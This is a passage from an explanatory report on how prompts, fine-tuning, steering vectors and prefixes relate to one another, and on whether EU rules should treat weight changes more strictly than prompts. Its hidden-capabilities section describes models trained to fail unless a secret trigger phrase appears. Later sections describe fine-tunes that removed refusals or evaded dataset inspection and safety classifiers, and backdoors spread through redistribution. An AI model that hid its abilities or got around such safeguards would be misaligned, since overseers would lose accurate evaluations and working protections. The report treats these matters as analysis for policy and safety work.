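where aᵢ is the attention vector for sample i without the prompt. They work through the layers in order, because a patch in an early layer changes what later layers receive. They also apply each change gradually and penalise large ones, to avoid fitting the samples too closely. The method changes the weights by solving equations and doesn't use ordinary training.

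On Gemma 3 1B, the results ranged from a perfect match to a large loss:

| Task | Accuracy with the prompt | Accuracy with the patch, no prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Adding or multiplying numbers | 100% | 100% |
| French to English | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Spanish to English | 98.4% | 95.0% |
| Country to capital | 79.0% | 47.6% |
| Recalling 4 invented dictionary entries | 100% | 100% |
| Recalling 32 invented dictionary entries | 100% | 91% |

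Arithmetic needed only ten examples. In another test, the model had to rewrite toxic comments politely. About as few comments were still toxic after the patched model rewrote them as after the prompted one did, 6.2% against 6.7%, but the patched model scored lower for keeping the original meaning, 62.2 against 68.1. Mazzawi and colleagues also report that recall of the dictionary entries dropped significantly when they phrased the questions differently from the samples.

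### Edits written by another model

In Skianis and Likas's main experiment, a frontier model wrote the weight change. In weight-space programming, one model reads and edits another's weights through ordinary code, without gradient-based training. The editor worked in a Python session with the smaller model loaded. It received 16 examples of a task and the test format, and could run the smaller model up to 50 times. The four hosted editors were Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra.

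On the six word and number tasks, editors most often measured how the examples shifted the model's internal activations, then wrote that shift into the weights, as the theory would suggest. Some added a detector so that the change took effect only in the test format. An average run cost between $4 and $7 for most editors and about $1 for GPT-6 Astra.

The researchers then tried something closer to an instruction. Adding "Let's think step by step" to a question helps many models with arithmetic, because they write out their reasoning before answering. The editor received 16 worked solutions to problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and no mention of this phrase. It had to make Qwen2.5-1.5B do better on the bare problem. These are the averages over four runs, each tested on 200 new problems:

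| Condition | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Original model, bare problem | 40.8% |
| Original model, with the phrase | 59.0% |
| Edited model, bare problem | 59.1% |
| Edited model, with the phrase | 58.4% |
| Original model, with 16 worked solutions | 67.4% |

The edit raised accuracy as much as the phrase did, and adding the phrase after the edit brought no further gain. The edit recovered 69% of the improvement that worked solutions gave over the problem alone. The edited models wrote out their reasoning in 99.6% of answers, and their performance on ordinary text was unchanged.

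These figures don't prove that the edited and prompted models were equivalent, because they compare only accuracy, and two models can each solve 59% of the problems without solving the same ones. Sampling error alone is about 3.5 percentage points for a single run. On the six simpler tasks, where the researchers compared individual answers, edited models repeated the prompted model's mistakes only 12% to 20% of the time.

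The four edits changed the model's internals in very different ways. One shifted the activations in almost the same direction as the phrase did, with a cosine similarity of 0.95, where 1 is the same direction and 0 is unrelated. Another scored only 0.16. The edits each altered between 3,069 and 13.8 million weights. Similar accuracy is therefore poor evidence of what an editor wrote into the weights.

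The editors may also have added their own knowledge, so their edits may do more than convert a prompt. In about half of the runs the researchers checked on the simpler tasks, the editor made up extra examples. When the researchers told GPT-6 Astra to use only the 16 examples it had received, its average accuracy on those tasks dropped from 92.6% to 81.0%, below context distillation's 88.0%.

### When conversion works

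Distillation and patching both copy what the prompted model does, including its weaknesses, so the model must already be able to do the task with the prompt. Askell and colleagues found that their long prompt usually lowered small models' scores on language and coding tests, so a faithful conversion would lower them too. An edited model that did better than the prompted one was no longer equivalent to it. On doubling numbers, for example, the prompted Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 80.6%, while every editor's finished runs averaged at least 96%.

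The prompt also has to stay the same. An assistant whose prompt includes today's prices or a customer's account details would need a new conversion whenever that information changed. Zhang and colleagues' trouble with 16 passages suggests that storing many such texts at once is harder still. Fine-tuning on a second task can also make a model worse at the first. When Skianis and Likas fine-tuned all the weights for English-to-French translation and then for adding seven to a number, translation accuracy fell to 0.8%, compared with 69.8% when they trained on both tasks together.

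The samples used for the conversion have to cover the ways people will use the model. When Skianis and Likas told GPT-6 Astra that they would test its edits on four wordings, average accuracy across those wordings rose from 32% to 78%, but accuracy on the original wording fell from 93% to 84%. Accuracy was still only 20.9% on five wordings they had not disclosed, so the edits covered the disclosed cases without capturing the task in general.

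Anything the model should keep doing belongs in D too. After distillation on one of the six tasks, Qwen2.5-0.5B's accuracy on the others, with examples in its prompt, fell by an average of seven percentage points. The size of the editors' changes was a useful warning sign of damage. None of the 44 edits that altered fewer than 100,000 weights made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, but five of the 14 that altered more than 10 million did.

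The training inputs also need to include challenges from users. Suppose someone distils the prompt with the false baking temperature, using only plain questions about recipes. The prompted and distilled copies might both answer 450°F every time and count as equivalent on that D, yet the distilled copy may keep its answer for longer when a user objects. Adding such objections to the training inputs should train the distilled copy to change its answer as readily as the prompted one.

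## When a prompt can stand in for a fine-tune

Context distillation starts with a prompt and trains a model's weights to have the same effect. Someone could instead start with a fine-tuned model and look for a prompt that makes the original model behave the same way. Such a prompt may not exist, and if it does, people may not be able to find it.

### The reachable set

A model's reachable set is the collection of behaviours that some prompt can produce from its fixed weights:

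R(θ) = { p(y | s, x; θ) : s is any prompt that fits in the model's input }

A prompt can replace a fine-tune on a given set of inputs if some member of R(θ) is functionally equivalent to the fine-tuned model on those inputs.

A toy example shows how fine-tuning changes this set. Suppose a model learned to predict coin flips from long runs of two coins, one that lands heads 20% of the time and one that lands heads 80% of the time. Its prompt is a list of earlier flips, which indicates which coin it is probably seeing. If the model gives probability w to the first coin, it predicts heads with probability

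0.2w + 0.8(1 − w)

Suppose a model has been trained on flips of two coins, one that lands heads 20% of the time and one that lands heads 80% of the time. A prompt containing only heads can raise the model's predicted probability of heads to 80%, but no higher. Fine-tuning on a third coin that lands heads more often could raise it to 95%. Fine-tuning could also make the model forget the 20% coin, so it can remove behaviours that a prompt could produce as well as add them.

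In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025) treat prompting in general this way, as giving evidence to a predictor whose range of possibilities comes from its training. They conclude that some limits of prompting can be overcome only by changing the weights. Their experiments used small networks. A large language model has learned from far more varied data than two coins, so it is much harder to determine what no prompt can make it do.

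Counting gives a cruder limit. The 500-word system prompt discussed earlier is 3 KB, or 24,000 bits, so there are at most 2²⁴⁰⁰⁰ different prompts of that size. The 84 MB adapter has about 671 million bits, so prompts that size can't match all possible adapters one for one. But many adapters behave almost identically, and people train only a tiny fraction of the possible ones, so this doesn't prove that no prompt can stand in for a particular fine-tune.

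### What a prefix cannot change

In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) looked for a stricter limit in the attention layers. They studied trained prefixes, which put freely chosen vectors at every layer. Any text prompt has the same effect as some prefix, so text prompts can't do anything that prefixes can't.

For each token i, an attention head computes weights Aᵢⱼ that determine how much it draws from each token j. The weights add up to 1. A one-token prefix at position 0 takes a share Aᵢ₀ and scales down the rest:

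new Aᵢⱼ = Aᵢⱼ × (1 − Aᵢ₀)

Suppose an attention head processing the word "tomato" puts a weight of 0.6 on "salad", 0.3 on "knife" and 0.1 on "the". If a prefix takes half the attention, these weights become 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. "Salad" still gets twice as much as "knife", and no prefix at that layer can change this ratio. Fine-tuning can, because it can alter the matrices that produce the weights.

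The prefix also adds something to the head's output. If tᵢ is the original output, s the prefix vector and W_V the matrix that turns tokens into values, the new output is

(1 − Aᵢ₀) tᵢ + Aᵢ₀ W_V s

The added vector always points in the direction of W_V s. The user's text affects only how much of it the head adds.

Petrov and colleagues trained a very small transformer to sort ten digits in ascending order, which it did correctly 91% of the time. Full fine-tuning taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, but training a one-token prefix instead gave 0% accuracy.

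Prefixes did much better at selecting skills the model already had. The researchers trained another model on four tasks: sorting numbers in ascending order, sorting them in descending order, adding one to each number and adding two to each. Nothing in the input indicated which task to do, so the model did each about a quarter of the time. A prefix trained for one task raised its accuracy to between 90% and 98%. In a deeper model, a ten-token prefix could also combine two skills, sorting the numbers and adding one, with 93% accuracy. But it reached only 1% on an unfamiliar task, replacing each number with a count of how often it appeared.

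A LoRA adapter with the same number of trained values as a 12-token prefix reached 92% at counting, while the prefix reached 0%, so the prefix's small size alone doesn't explain its failure. The adapter changed only the feed-forward layers, not the attention matrices, so it could affect attention only indirectly, by changing what later layers received. A prefix can do that too, though in more limited ways, so the fixed ratios within one layer can't fully explain its failure either.

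*PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) gives another reason to doubt that explanation. It found that prefixes changed attention patterns considerably in large language models, and longer prefixes changed them more, but prefixes still performed badly. This doesn't necessarily contradict the proof, which shows only that a prefix can't change the relative attention weights on the original tokens within one layer. A long prefix can still draw much of the attention to itself.

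In the failed experiments, training didn't find a suitable prefix, but one may still have existed. The first version of the 2023 paper called prefixes "strictly less expressive" than full fine-tuning. In April 2024 Petrov and colleagues changed this to "potentially less expressive".

### Prefixes that can approximate any function

In his Oxford thesis, *Universal In-context Approximation*, Petrov (2025) recounts trying to prove a firmer limit. He looked for two functions that no single transformer could produce by prompting alone, and kept failing. In *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (2024), he, Torr and Bibi proved almost the opposite. They showed that a single transformer, with weights chosen once and then fixed, can approximate any continuous function to any required accuracy when given the right prefix.

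The proof uses attention as a kind of lookup table. In a simplified version, each prefix vector pᵢ marks a point and stores an answer aᵢ. The head compares the input x with every point and averages the answers, giving the nearest points the most weight:

output = Σ exp(β x·pᵢ) aᵢ / Σ exp(β x·pᵢ)

Here β controls how sharply the head favours nearby points. With four points on a circle, β = 5 and an input at 20°, the calculation is:

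```
stored point   answer    x·p     exp(5 x·p)   share of attention
0°               10      0.940     109.78          95.0%
90°              20      0.342       5.53           4.8%
180°             30     −0.940       0.01           0.0%
270°             40     −0.342       0.18           0.2%

output: about 10.5
```

Changing the stored answers changes the function, and adding points makes the approximation more accurate. The head computes the function through the input's attention to the prefix, so it never has to redistribute attention among the user's own tokens. The two results are therefore compatible, but the second depends on assumptions that ordinary prompting doesn't meet.

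The researchers constructed the weights for this purpose, and Petrov leaves open whether ordinary training produces weights with the same property. Some weights clearly lack it. If a feed-forward layer multiplies everything by zero and no connection bypasses it, no prefix can restore the lost information. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) proves that, under mild assumptions, no prompt of any length can make a single-layer transformer with given weights reproduce certain datasets. The proof uses two examples that share a token, which ties their outputs together. The positive result also ignores rounding errors and parts of real models such as normalisation, which would limit how heavily an attention head can weight the nearest point.

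Prefix length is another obstacle, because greater accuracy requires a longer prefix, though not necessarily a larger model. For a plain lookup table on a sphere with m dimensions, halving the distance between points takes about 2ᵐ times as many points, or about a thousand times as many with ten dimensions.

The proof also relies on continuous vectors, while text prompts consist of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. LLaMA-7B's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so there are 32,000³²⁰⁰⁰ possible rules that turn one input token into one output token, but only 32,000ⁿ prompts of n tokens. For every rule to have its own text prompt, some prompts would have to be at least 32,000 tokens long, whatever the model's weights. Petrov and colleagues constructed a transformer in which a single continuous vector can select any of these rules.

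The difference was smaller in a real model. When the researchers started LLaMA-7B with each of its 32,000 tokens in turn, they got 24,426 different completions. When they replaced the token with freely chosen vectors, they found 46,812 different ten-token sequences, without searching exhaustively.

Evidence from larger models suggests that the 2023 paper was too pessimistic about text. It predicted that a model couldn't learn to translate an unfamiliar language from its prompt, even with many translated examples. Petrov describes later tests on Kalamang, a language with a single grammar book. With parts of the book in the prompt, large commercial models came close to human performance. Other researchers then found that the models had learned mainly from the book's translated sentences and little from its grammar explanations. These models already knew how to translate between other languages,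 which may be why a few examples of a new one helped so much.

### Steering as a middle ground

Someone who can't find a suitable prompt can change the model's activations while it runs. Like prompting, this leaves the stored weights unchanged, but it adds numbers inside the network rather than text that a user could type.

Xu and colleagues describe fine-tuning, LoRA and steering vectors with one formula. If h is a layer's input and m the strength of the change, the layer's output shifts by

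Δh = m (ΔW h + Δb)

With LoRA, the weight change ΔW is BA and the bias change Δb is zero, so the shift depends on the input, whereas a steering vector leaves ΔW at zero and shifts every input by the same amount. The researchers compared all three methods on Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B. As they increased the strength, the model's preference for the target trait rose steadily and then levelled off. Its ability to give coherent, relevant answers was highest near zero strength and declined as the change grew. The curves had similar shapes for all three methods.

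A shift that varies with the input can come much closer to fine-tuning. In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) trained small functions that adjust the activations after each block of the network. Averaged across tasks, accuracy was within 0.2% to 0.9% of full fine-tuning, though the functions had only 0.04% as many parameters as the model. They explain this mathematically for small changes, where altering a layer's weights has nearly the same effect as altering its activations.

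The two methods can still reach different functions. A block adds its input x to the output of its feed-forward network, F(x). In a one-number version, let F(x) equal x for positive inputs and zero for negative ones. Fine-tuning multiplies F(x) by some α, and steering multiplies the whole sum by some β:

```
                                  x = 2     x = −2
original, x + F(x)                  4         −2
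target A                            6         −2
target B                            8         −4

fine-tuning, x + αF(x):     reaches A with α = 2, never reaches B
steering, β(x + F(x)):      reaches B with β = 2, never reaches A
```

Fine-tuning can't reach B because F(−2) is zero, and multiplying zero changes nothing. Steering can't reach A because it must scale both outputs by the same factor. Adila and colleagues found that training both kinds of change together could improve accuracy by up to 3.8% over either alone.

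Steering is also closely related to prompting with examples. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, model both as changes to how strongly a model believes that some concept applies, such as a particular persona. Examples in the prompt add evidence for the concept, while steering changes the model's starting belief. The two effects add up:

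log-odds of the concept = am + b + γN¹⁻ᵅ

N is the number of examples, m is the steering strength, b reflects the starting belief, and a, γ and α are constants that the researchers estimate from the model's behaviour. Suppose, with invented values, that a = 2, b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. The persona becomes more likely than not when the log-odds pass zero:

```
no steering (m = 0):            √N = 6     N = 36 examples
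steering towards (m = 1):       √N = 4     N = 16 examples
steering away (m = −1):         √N = 8     N = 64 examples
```

In this case, a steering vector of strength 1 replaces 20 examples. The researchers tested the formula on Llama 3.1 8B with yes-or-no questions about five personas, including psychopathy and moral nihilism. Its predictions correlated at 0.98 with average results not used to fit it. But the pattern didn't hold at high steering strengths, and on some models, such as Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that if a model doesn't represent a concept at all, no amount of steering will change its belief in that concept. The coin-flipping model had the same limitation, since no prompt could make it consider a third coin.

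*One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) gives an exact condition for steering to match a prompt within an attention layer. The method controls how much attention a single prefix token gets and shifts its value by a vector r. This shift adds M r to the layer's output, where M is a matrix. The match is exact only if M r equals the difference between the prompt's effect and the effect of the unshifted token. Both M and this difference depend on the hidden state at that point, so a vector that works for one input may not work for another. The same problem arises when storing a prompt as one fixed weight change.

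Shifting activations can also reproduce some weight changes. *Efficient LLM Adaptation with Forward-Only Passes* (Huang, Balashankar and Aminifar, 2026) splits a weight matrix into simple components, W = Σ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ, and deletes some of the smallest. For an input x, deleting component i removes σᵢ(vᵢ·x)uᵢ from the layer's output, so subtracting that vector while leaving the weights unchanged gives the same output. The vector depends on the input and is not text that a user could type. Deleting components is also not ordinary fine-tuning, so the conversion doesn't show that every fine-tune has a prompt equivalent.

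Dingler (2026) points out in *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* that using soft prompts requires access to a model's internals, which customers of a hosted service usually lack. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has that access. They can use soft prompts, prefixes and steering as well as text, so they can reproduce more fine-tunes without changing the stored weights.

### Hidden capabilities

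A successful prompt proves that a model can produce a behaviour. Failure is very little evidence that it can't, because training can hide a capability so well that testers who only write prompts conclude the model lacks it. Fine-tuning can then bring the capability out, as it did with the biology answers that gpt-oss had refused to give.

Sometimes a prompt that works exists but is practically impossible to find. Suppose a developer trains a model to fail chemistry questions unless the prompt contains a secret phrase of ten tokens. Correct answers are in the model's reachable set, because the phrase brings them out. But with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a tester would have about 10⁴⁵ possible phrases to search. Fine-tuning on some correct answers might recover the capability even if the tester doesn't know the phrase.

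The deletion experiments by Huang, Balashankar and Aminifar offer a real, though less deliberate, example. They tested GPT-J, an older open-weight model with 6 billion parameters, on several datasets before and after removing components from its weights:

| Dataset | Original accuracy | After deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Bios Gender (short biographies) | 70.9% | 97.5% |
| Epistemic Reasoning | 37.1% | 62.8% |
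| CounterFact | 13.1% | 24.0% |
| HotPotQA | 19.6% | 20.6% |

Deleting parts of a matrix is unlikely to teach a model new facts, so the model probably already had much of the ability but didn't show it on the original test. But the researchers used labelled examples to choose what to delete, which may have fitted the model to the format of each test. A better prompt might also have closed some of the gap.

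Prompting can sometimes uncover a hidden capability easily. For example, the models trained to act incapable revealed their ability when they could no longer choose "I don't know". Petrov and colleagues similarly conclude that if a prompt can't give a model new skills, a successful jailbreak shows that safety training had only masked a skill. This reasoning works best for short prompts, since a long one could supply the missing information itself.

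They also suggest that if training a prefix for a task fails, the model probably lacks a skill the task requires. This inference is riskier, because the training may have missed a prefix that would have worked. Testers who write text prompts by hand explore far fewer possibilities, so their failures are even weaker evidence that the model lacks the skill.

### Conditions for replacing a fine-tune

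Whether a prompt can replace a fine-tune depends on several conditions, some of which can compensate for others. For example, a long enough prompt can supply facts the model lacks. The need to resist adversarial users depends on who is using the model. A public chatbot has to keep following its instructions when users try to override them, but someone running a downloaded model alone has no reason to override their own prompt.

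| Condition | What it does to substitutability | Example that passes | Example that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The knowledge or skill is already present | The prompt only has to select or combine what the model can do | Choosing descending order in a model trained to sort both ways | Getting descending order from the small model trained only on ascending order |
| The prompt has enough room | Examples and facts can make up for some missing knowledge | A 500-word guide to a company's writing style | A 500-word prompt meant to hold 32,000 unrelated word pairs |
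| The model obeys its instructions | The prompt's effect is strong enough to match training under ordinary conditions | A few simple rules in a text adventure game | Twenty such rules, which the models tested almost never followed together |
| No user is adversarial | The prompted version need not resist challenges as well as a trained one | A company summarising its own documents | A public chatbot with a false baking temperature, when users object |
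| The person can insert vectors as well as text | More fine-tunes have a substitute that leaves the stored weights unchanged | A steering function on a downloaded model | The same function on a hosted service that accepts only text |

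## Should weight changes face stricter rules than prompts?

If a prompt, a steering vector and a fine-tune can give a model the same behaviour, a rule that applies only to the fine-tune needs further justification. The best-known European positions don't include heavy duties for everyone who fine-tunes. The European Commission's *General FAQ* defends the one-third rule as sparing the vast majority of developers an excessive burden. Williams and colleagues would begin with voluntary guidance for everyone and binding duties for original developers. They would add duties for downstream developers only if those developers can still raise risk to an unacceptable level.

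Hacker and Holweg would let a risky prompt count as a substantial modification, but they expect most substantial modifications to change the weights, because weight changes typically affect how a model functions. Supporters of stricter rules for fine-tuning can defend that presumption with four arguments, based on depth, capability, distribution and ease of administration.

### The argument from depth

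1. *Fine-tuned behaviour is usually deeper than prompted behaviour.* There are clear exceptions, including shallow refusals and prompts that resist persuasion better than fine-tuning does, but a general rule can tolerate them. Fine-tuning has usually held up better when a false claim or a persona conflicts with what the model originally learned.
2. *Deep behaviour is harder to correct.* A customer can't delete a company's system prompt either, so both versions of the cake-baking assistant may seem equally out of reach. However, the customer can argue, and the prompted assistant is more likely to back down. The company can also fix a bad prompt by editing a line, while a bad fine-tune means returning to the original weights or training again.
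3. *Behaviour that is harder to correct needs stricter rules.* This premise is the weakest. A refusal to help with a biological weapon is better if it is deep, and a rule triggered by depth would burden a developer for making it so. Supporters could limit the rule to deep changes that increase risk. Risk would then decide whether the rule applies, and depth would affect only how serious the case is.

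So the argument can justify heavier duties for a harmful fine-tune than for an equally harmful prompt, but not duties for harmless fine-tunes.

### The argument from capability

1. *Fine-tuning can produce capabilities that prompting can't.* Failing to find a suitable prompt doesn't prove this, and a long prompt can sometimes supply what a model lacks. The best reply is practical. A suitable prompt may exist, but an attacker still has to find it, and fine-tuning may be far easier.
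2. *New capabilities are what make a modification dangerous.* Many dangerous fine-tunes add no capability and only remove refusals. The European Commission (2025) doesn't accept existing or planned safeguards as a reason to leave a highly capable model out of the systemic-risk category, so removing them needn't change the model's category. Supporters can reply that capability should mean whatever people can actually get out of a model. Removing refusals would then count, but so would a jailbreak prompt. Williams and colleagues cite research in which prompts overrode safety controls in models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.
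3. *A rule on fine-tuning would catch the modifications that add capability.* It would also catch fine-tunes that only make emails more polite, and it would miss tools. Much of the improvement in gpt-oss's biology scores came from a web browser. Supporters could limit the rule to highly capable models, where a modification is more likely to create an unacceptable risk. That would spare many harmless fine-tunes but still leave out tools.

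The evidence of actual harm is limited. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material. This shows that modified weights matter in practice, but not what people could have done with prompts alone. Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verifiable cases in which a downstream developer caused concrete harm. They suggest this may be because it is hard to prove that the modification caused the harm.

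Lawmakers can also target a harmful purpose without restricting fine-tuning in general. Williams and colleagues describe a UK bill that would criminalise AI models optimised to create child sexual abuse material. The offence would depend on what someone optimised the model to do, however little training that took.

### The argument from distribution

1. *People copy fine-tunes, and nobody can recall the copies.* Prompts spread even more easily, since they are short enough to paste into a forum post, and nobody can recall a published jailbreak. But the recipient of a prompt usually chooses to add it to a model. A merged fine-tune arrives as the model itself. Casper and colleagues note that open-weight models often pass through many stages of modification and redistribution, across several jurisdictions, and that a single participant can introduce a backdoor. The European Commission can ask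 a provider to recall a model from the market, but that doesn't remove it from other people's computers.
2. *Recipients can read and remove a prompt but can't inspect a fine-tune.* The contrast isn't this sharp for every file. A recipient can unload a separate adapter, and can't read a soft prompt. Someone who has the original weights can also find out which numbers changed. That doesn't reveal what the change does, however, and even the training data may not reveal it. Williams and colleagues describe a study in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-4 through OpenAI's own service to act on harmful instructions. Their method got past both inspection of the dataset and classifiers that screened inputs and outputs.
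3. *Hidden changes that spread need stricter rules for whoever makes them.* Recipients mainly lack information, so a label might be enough. It could name the original model, the training data and the intended change without making the fine-tuner responsible for a full risk assessment. A malicious fine-tuner might lie on the label, but would probably ignore a duty to test as well.

This is a good argument for labelling published fine-tunes. It applies equally to soft prompts and steering vectors, which recipients can't read either. It gives no reason to regulate a fine-tune that never leaves its maker's computer.

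### The argument from administrability

1. *Regulators can check compute and weight files.* Comparing two files shows immediately whether the weights differ. Compute is harder to check, because a regulator has to rely on the modifier's records. The European Commission lets modifiers choose how to estimate it, but expects them to document their assumptions. Some changes can't be measured this way at all. Pacchiardi and colleagues list compute, cost and quantity of data as possible measures of a modification, but mark all three as inapplicable to quantisation. Supporters can reply that records are still easier to audit than behaviour, and that the regulator could use a separate measure for quantisation, such as the number of bits.
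2. *Behaviour is expensive to measure.* Pacchiardi and colleagues expect it to be only "moderately burdensome", and an evaluator may already have some of the results from classifying the original model. But a moderate burden for a research group could be prohibitive for a one-person company. A model can also answer the same question differently each time, so testers need enough samples to distinguish a real change from chance.
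3. *A cheap rule is better than an accurate but expensive one.* This is true only if the cheap measure tracks risk reasonably well, and compute misses fine-tunes that remove refusals in minutes. A cheap check can still help to decide which modifications need an expensive test.

Suppose people publish 10,000 fine-tunes, 50 of them dangerous. A proper test costs €2,000, and a short risk questionnaire costs €20 to complete. The figures below are invented:

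```
policy                              full tests   dangerous found   total cost
test every fine-tune                  10,000           50          €20,000,000
test those above the compute line          2            0               €4,000
questionnaire, then test 400             400           35           €1,000,000
```

The questionnaire finds fewer dangerous fine-tunes than universal testing does, but each one it finds costs about €29,000, compared with €400,000 under universal testing. Its value depends on honest answers and on how well it picks out the risky cases. It doesn't need a question about whether someone changed the weights, so the same approach could work for prompts. The administrative case for a simple first check is therefore stronger than the case for basing that check on compute.

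### The case for ignoring the route

A rule that depends on the technique gives people a reason to switch techniques. Hacker and Holweg expect companies to arrange their roles to avoid becoming providers, and think companies should do so. If fine-tuning required registration and prompting didn't, a company could move a persona out of an adapter and into a system prompt. This might leave the public better off, because outsiders could read the prompt if the company published it, and users could challenge the persona more easily. Moving the persona into a steering vector would help less, since nobody can read the vector as text and the persona may resist challenges nearly as well as a fine-tuned one.

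The amount of training is also a poor guide to how much a change matters. An outsider can cross the Commission's threshold by training a model on trillions of tokens of ordinary legal text, but not by briefly training it to comply with dangerous requests.

Bad medical advice from a chatbot does the same harm whether it results from a prompt or a change to the weights. Harm can even increase when nobody has changed the system that causes it. CERRE gives the example of a hospital where one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses that score to set its alarm thresholds on the ward. An update makes the scores more accurate for elderly patients. But the ward system was validated on the old scores, so its warnings may get worse even though its own prompts and weights haven't changed.

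Some legal rules, such as the AI Act's rule on changing a system's purpose, already apply regardless of whether a company uses fine-tuning or prompting. Hacker and Holweg argue that a rule on branding should do the same. In their view, a company that offers its staff an unmodified model as "PromptCompany-GPT" becomes the model's provider because it lends the model its reputation. It could avoid this by choosing an invented name such as "UnicornGPT".

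They also cite liability law, under which someone who modifies a model may have to pay for the harm it causes even if they are not a provider under the AI Act. Courts can then look at what the model did, so nobody has to classify every modification in advance. But liability comes too late to prevent the harm, and it works badly when nobody can trace who made the change.

### What a behavioural rule would cost

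A rule that treated prompts and weight changes alike would cover far more people. Williams and colleagues report that Microsoft's hosted service for OpenAI models, which lets customers modify them, grew from over 1,000 organisations in early 2023 to over 18,000 by the end of that year. A rule on prompts would also reach almost every business that sets up a chatbot. CERRE warns that setting too low a threshold for what counts as changing a system's purpose could turn many ordinary deployers into providers of high-risk systems, against the Act's aim of keeping duties proportionate to risk.

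One way to protect small developers is to put the duties on the original developer. In discussing which models the Act should cover, Hacker and Holweg argue that one company can usually reduce a risk at the source more cheaply than a thousand companies can later. Williams and colleagues also favour duties on original developers, but see two drawbacks. Developers might restrict harmless modifications, and the regulator might be unable to intervene directly if the developer's safeguards failed. The second problem is particularly serious for open weights, because the developer can't intervene either.

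Even if everyone could afford the tests, regulators would have to decide how much change is too much. The answer depends partly on the measure. Besides adding up the changes in a model's capability profile, Pacchiardi and colleagues consider counting only the largest one. Suppose one fine-tune raises every level slightly and another raises a single level a lot:

```
                       changes in level        sum     largest
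broad fine-tune        0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5      2.0       0.5
narrow fine-tune       0,   0,   0,   1.5      1.5       1.5
```

A threshold of 1.8 on the sum of the changes flags only the broad fine-tune, while a threshold of 1 on the largest change flags only the narrow one. A regulator worried about a single dangerous skill might prefer the threshold on the largest change, although it could still miss a gain in chemistry that is measured only as part of a broad domain.

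A modification can also reduce several risks and increase another. Hacker and Holweg would treat such a modification as insubstantial if the reduced risks matter most for the system's intended purpose. A customer-service fine-tune that makes fewer false statements but gives slightly more help with explosives might therefore count as insubstantial. This seems reasonable for a company's own chatbot but not for published weights, because people who download them can ignore the intended purpose.

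A behavioural rule also needs a baseline. CERRE points out that general-purpose systems have no initial conformity assessment to compare a later version with. Open-weight models make comparison easier because anyone can keep the original weights and test both versions. Hacker and Holweg recommend keeping the original for this reason. They would have the original developer test general behaviour and the customiser test the adapted version in its intended setting.

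### Disclosing system prompts

Requiring developers to disclose their prompts would be a lighter alternative to testing every prompt. Some developers of hosted chatbots already do this voluntarily. Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude apps, and xAI began publishing Grok's in May 2025, after the chatbot repeatedly raised claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt.

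European rules require much less. The European Commission's FAQ lists what a model provider must tell companies that build on the model, including intended tasks, acceptable-use policies and information about training data. The list doesn't include the system prompts those companies write. Hacker and Holweg propose a database of general-purpose models and their modifications. Since they count some prompts as substantial modifications, it could include the riskiest prompts.

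Disclosing the prompt would be especially useful for products built on open-weight models, because an outsider with the prompt, the weights and the other settings could rerun the assistant and test it without the company's help. However, a published prompt might reveal trade secrets or help people get around its restrictions. Many products also build a new prompt for each conversation, sometimes with personal data. A regulator could instead require companies to keep a dated record of the fixed part of the prompt and hand it over after a serious complaint.

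The same duty to disclose would reveal much less about a fine-tune than about a prompt. Anyone who reads the instruction "recommend our own products first" knows roughly what the company changed, but they would see only numbers in an 84 MB adapter. To give outsiders comparable information, the fine-tuner would have to describe the training data and publish test results. This is a reason to ask more of people who publish weight changes, even under a rule that aims to treat both techniques equally.

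### Six cases near the line

In each case below, an outsider starts with an ordinary open-weight model and supplies the result commercially in the EU. The licence is the older Gemma terms, chosen because they define derivatives in detail. Under Apache 2.0, the outsider would mostly just have to keep notices and mark changed files. The pre-release tests are ones the original developer might run before publishing the weights. In the last case, the person who trains the modified model should also test it. A dagger (†) marks a verdict inferred from the wording of a rule or the design of a test.

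| Case | EU guidance | Older Gemma terms | Pre-release test | Would depth or equivalence decide otherwise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One persona, by prompt and by distilled adapter | Neither author becomes a provider† | Adapter probably a derivative; no express duty for the prompt† | Prompt tests cover the prompt; the adapter needs fine-tuning tests† | Equivalence would treat them alike; depth might not |
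| Default system prompt in a chat template | Not a provider† | Probably a modified file that needs marking† | Missed if testers use only the original template† | Both would treat it like any other prompt |
| Trained soft prompt | Not a provider†; Pacchiardi and colleagues list it under fine-tuning | Probably a work based on the model† | Text prompts may miss it; fine-tuning tests probably cover its effects† | Depth is unknown; equivalence depends on the behaviour |
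| Steering vector file | Not a provider†; model unchanged, according to Pacchiardi and colleagues | Unclear† | Tse and colleagues include steering | Depth varies by model; equivalence ignores how someone stores the vector |
| Quantised copy | Not a provider†; model changed, according to Pacchiardi and colleagues | A modification, so restrictions pass on† | Tse and colleagues include quantisation | Equivalence would often exempt it |
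| Model trained to believe its prompt | Too little compute for the trainer, none for the prompt writer† | Trained model a derivative; no express duty for later prompts† | Missed unless testers put false claims in the prompt† | Depth would treat the later prompts more strictly |

In the persona case, suppose a company uses its system prompt to generate 10,000 answers of 300 tokens each and distils them into an adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model. For systemic-risk models, the European Commission also counts the compute used to generate training data that isn't public. Even if that compute were counted here, the total would be about a millionth of the one-third threshold. The licence is stricter on the adapter than on the prompt, although customers may be unable to tell the two versions apart. Depth gives some support to that distinction if the model with the adapter keeps the persona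 longer than the prompted one when users object, but not if the company included such objections in the training data and the model with the adapter drops the persona just as readily.

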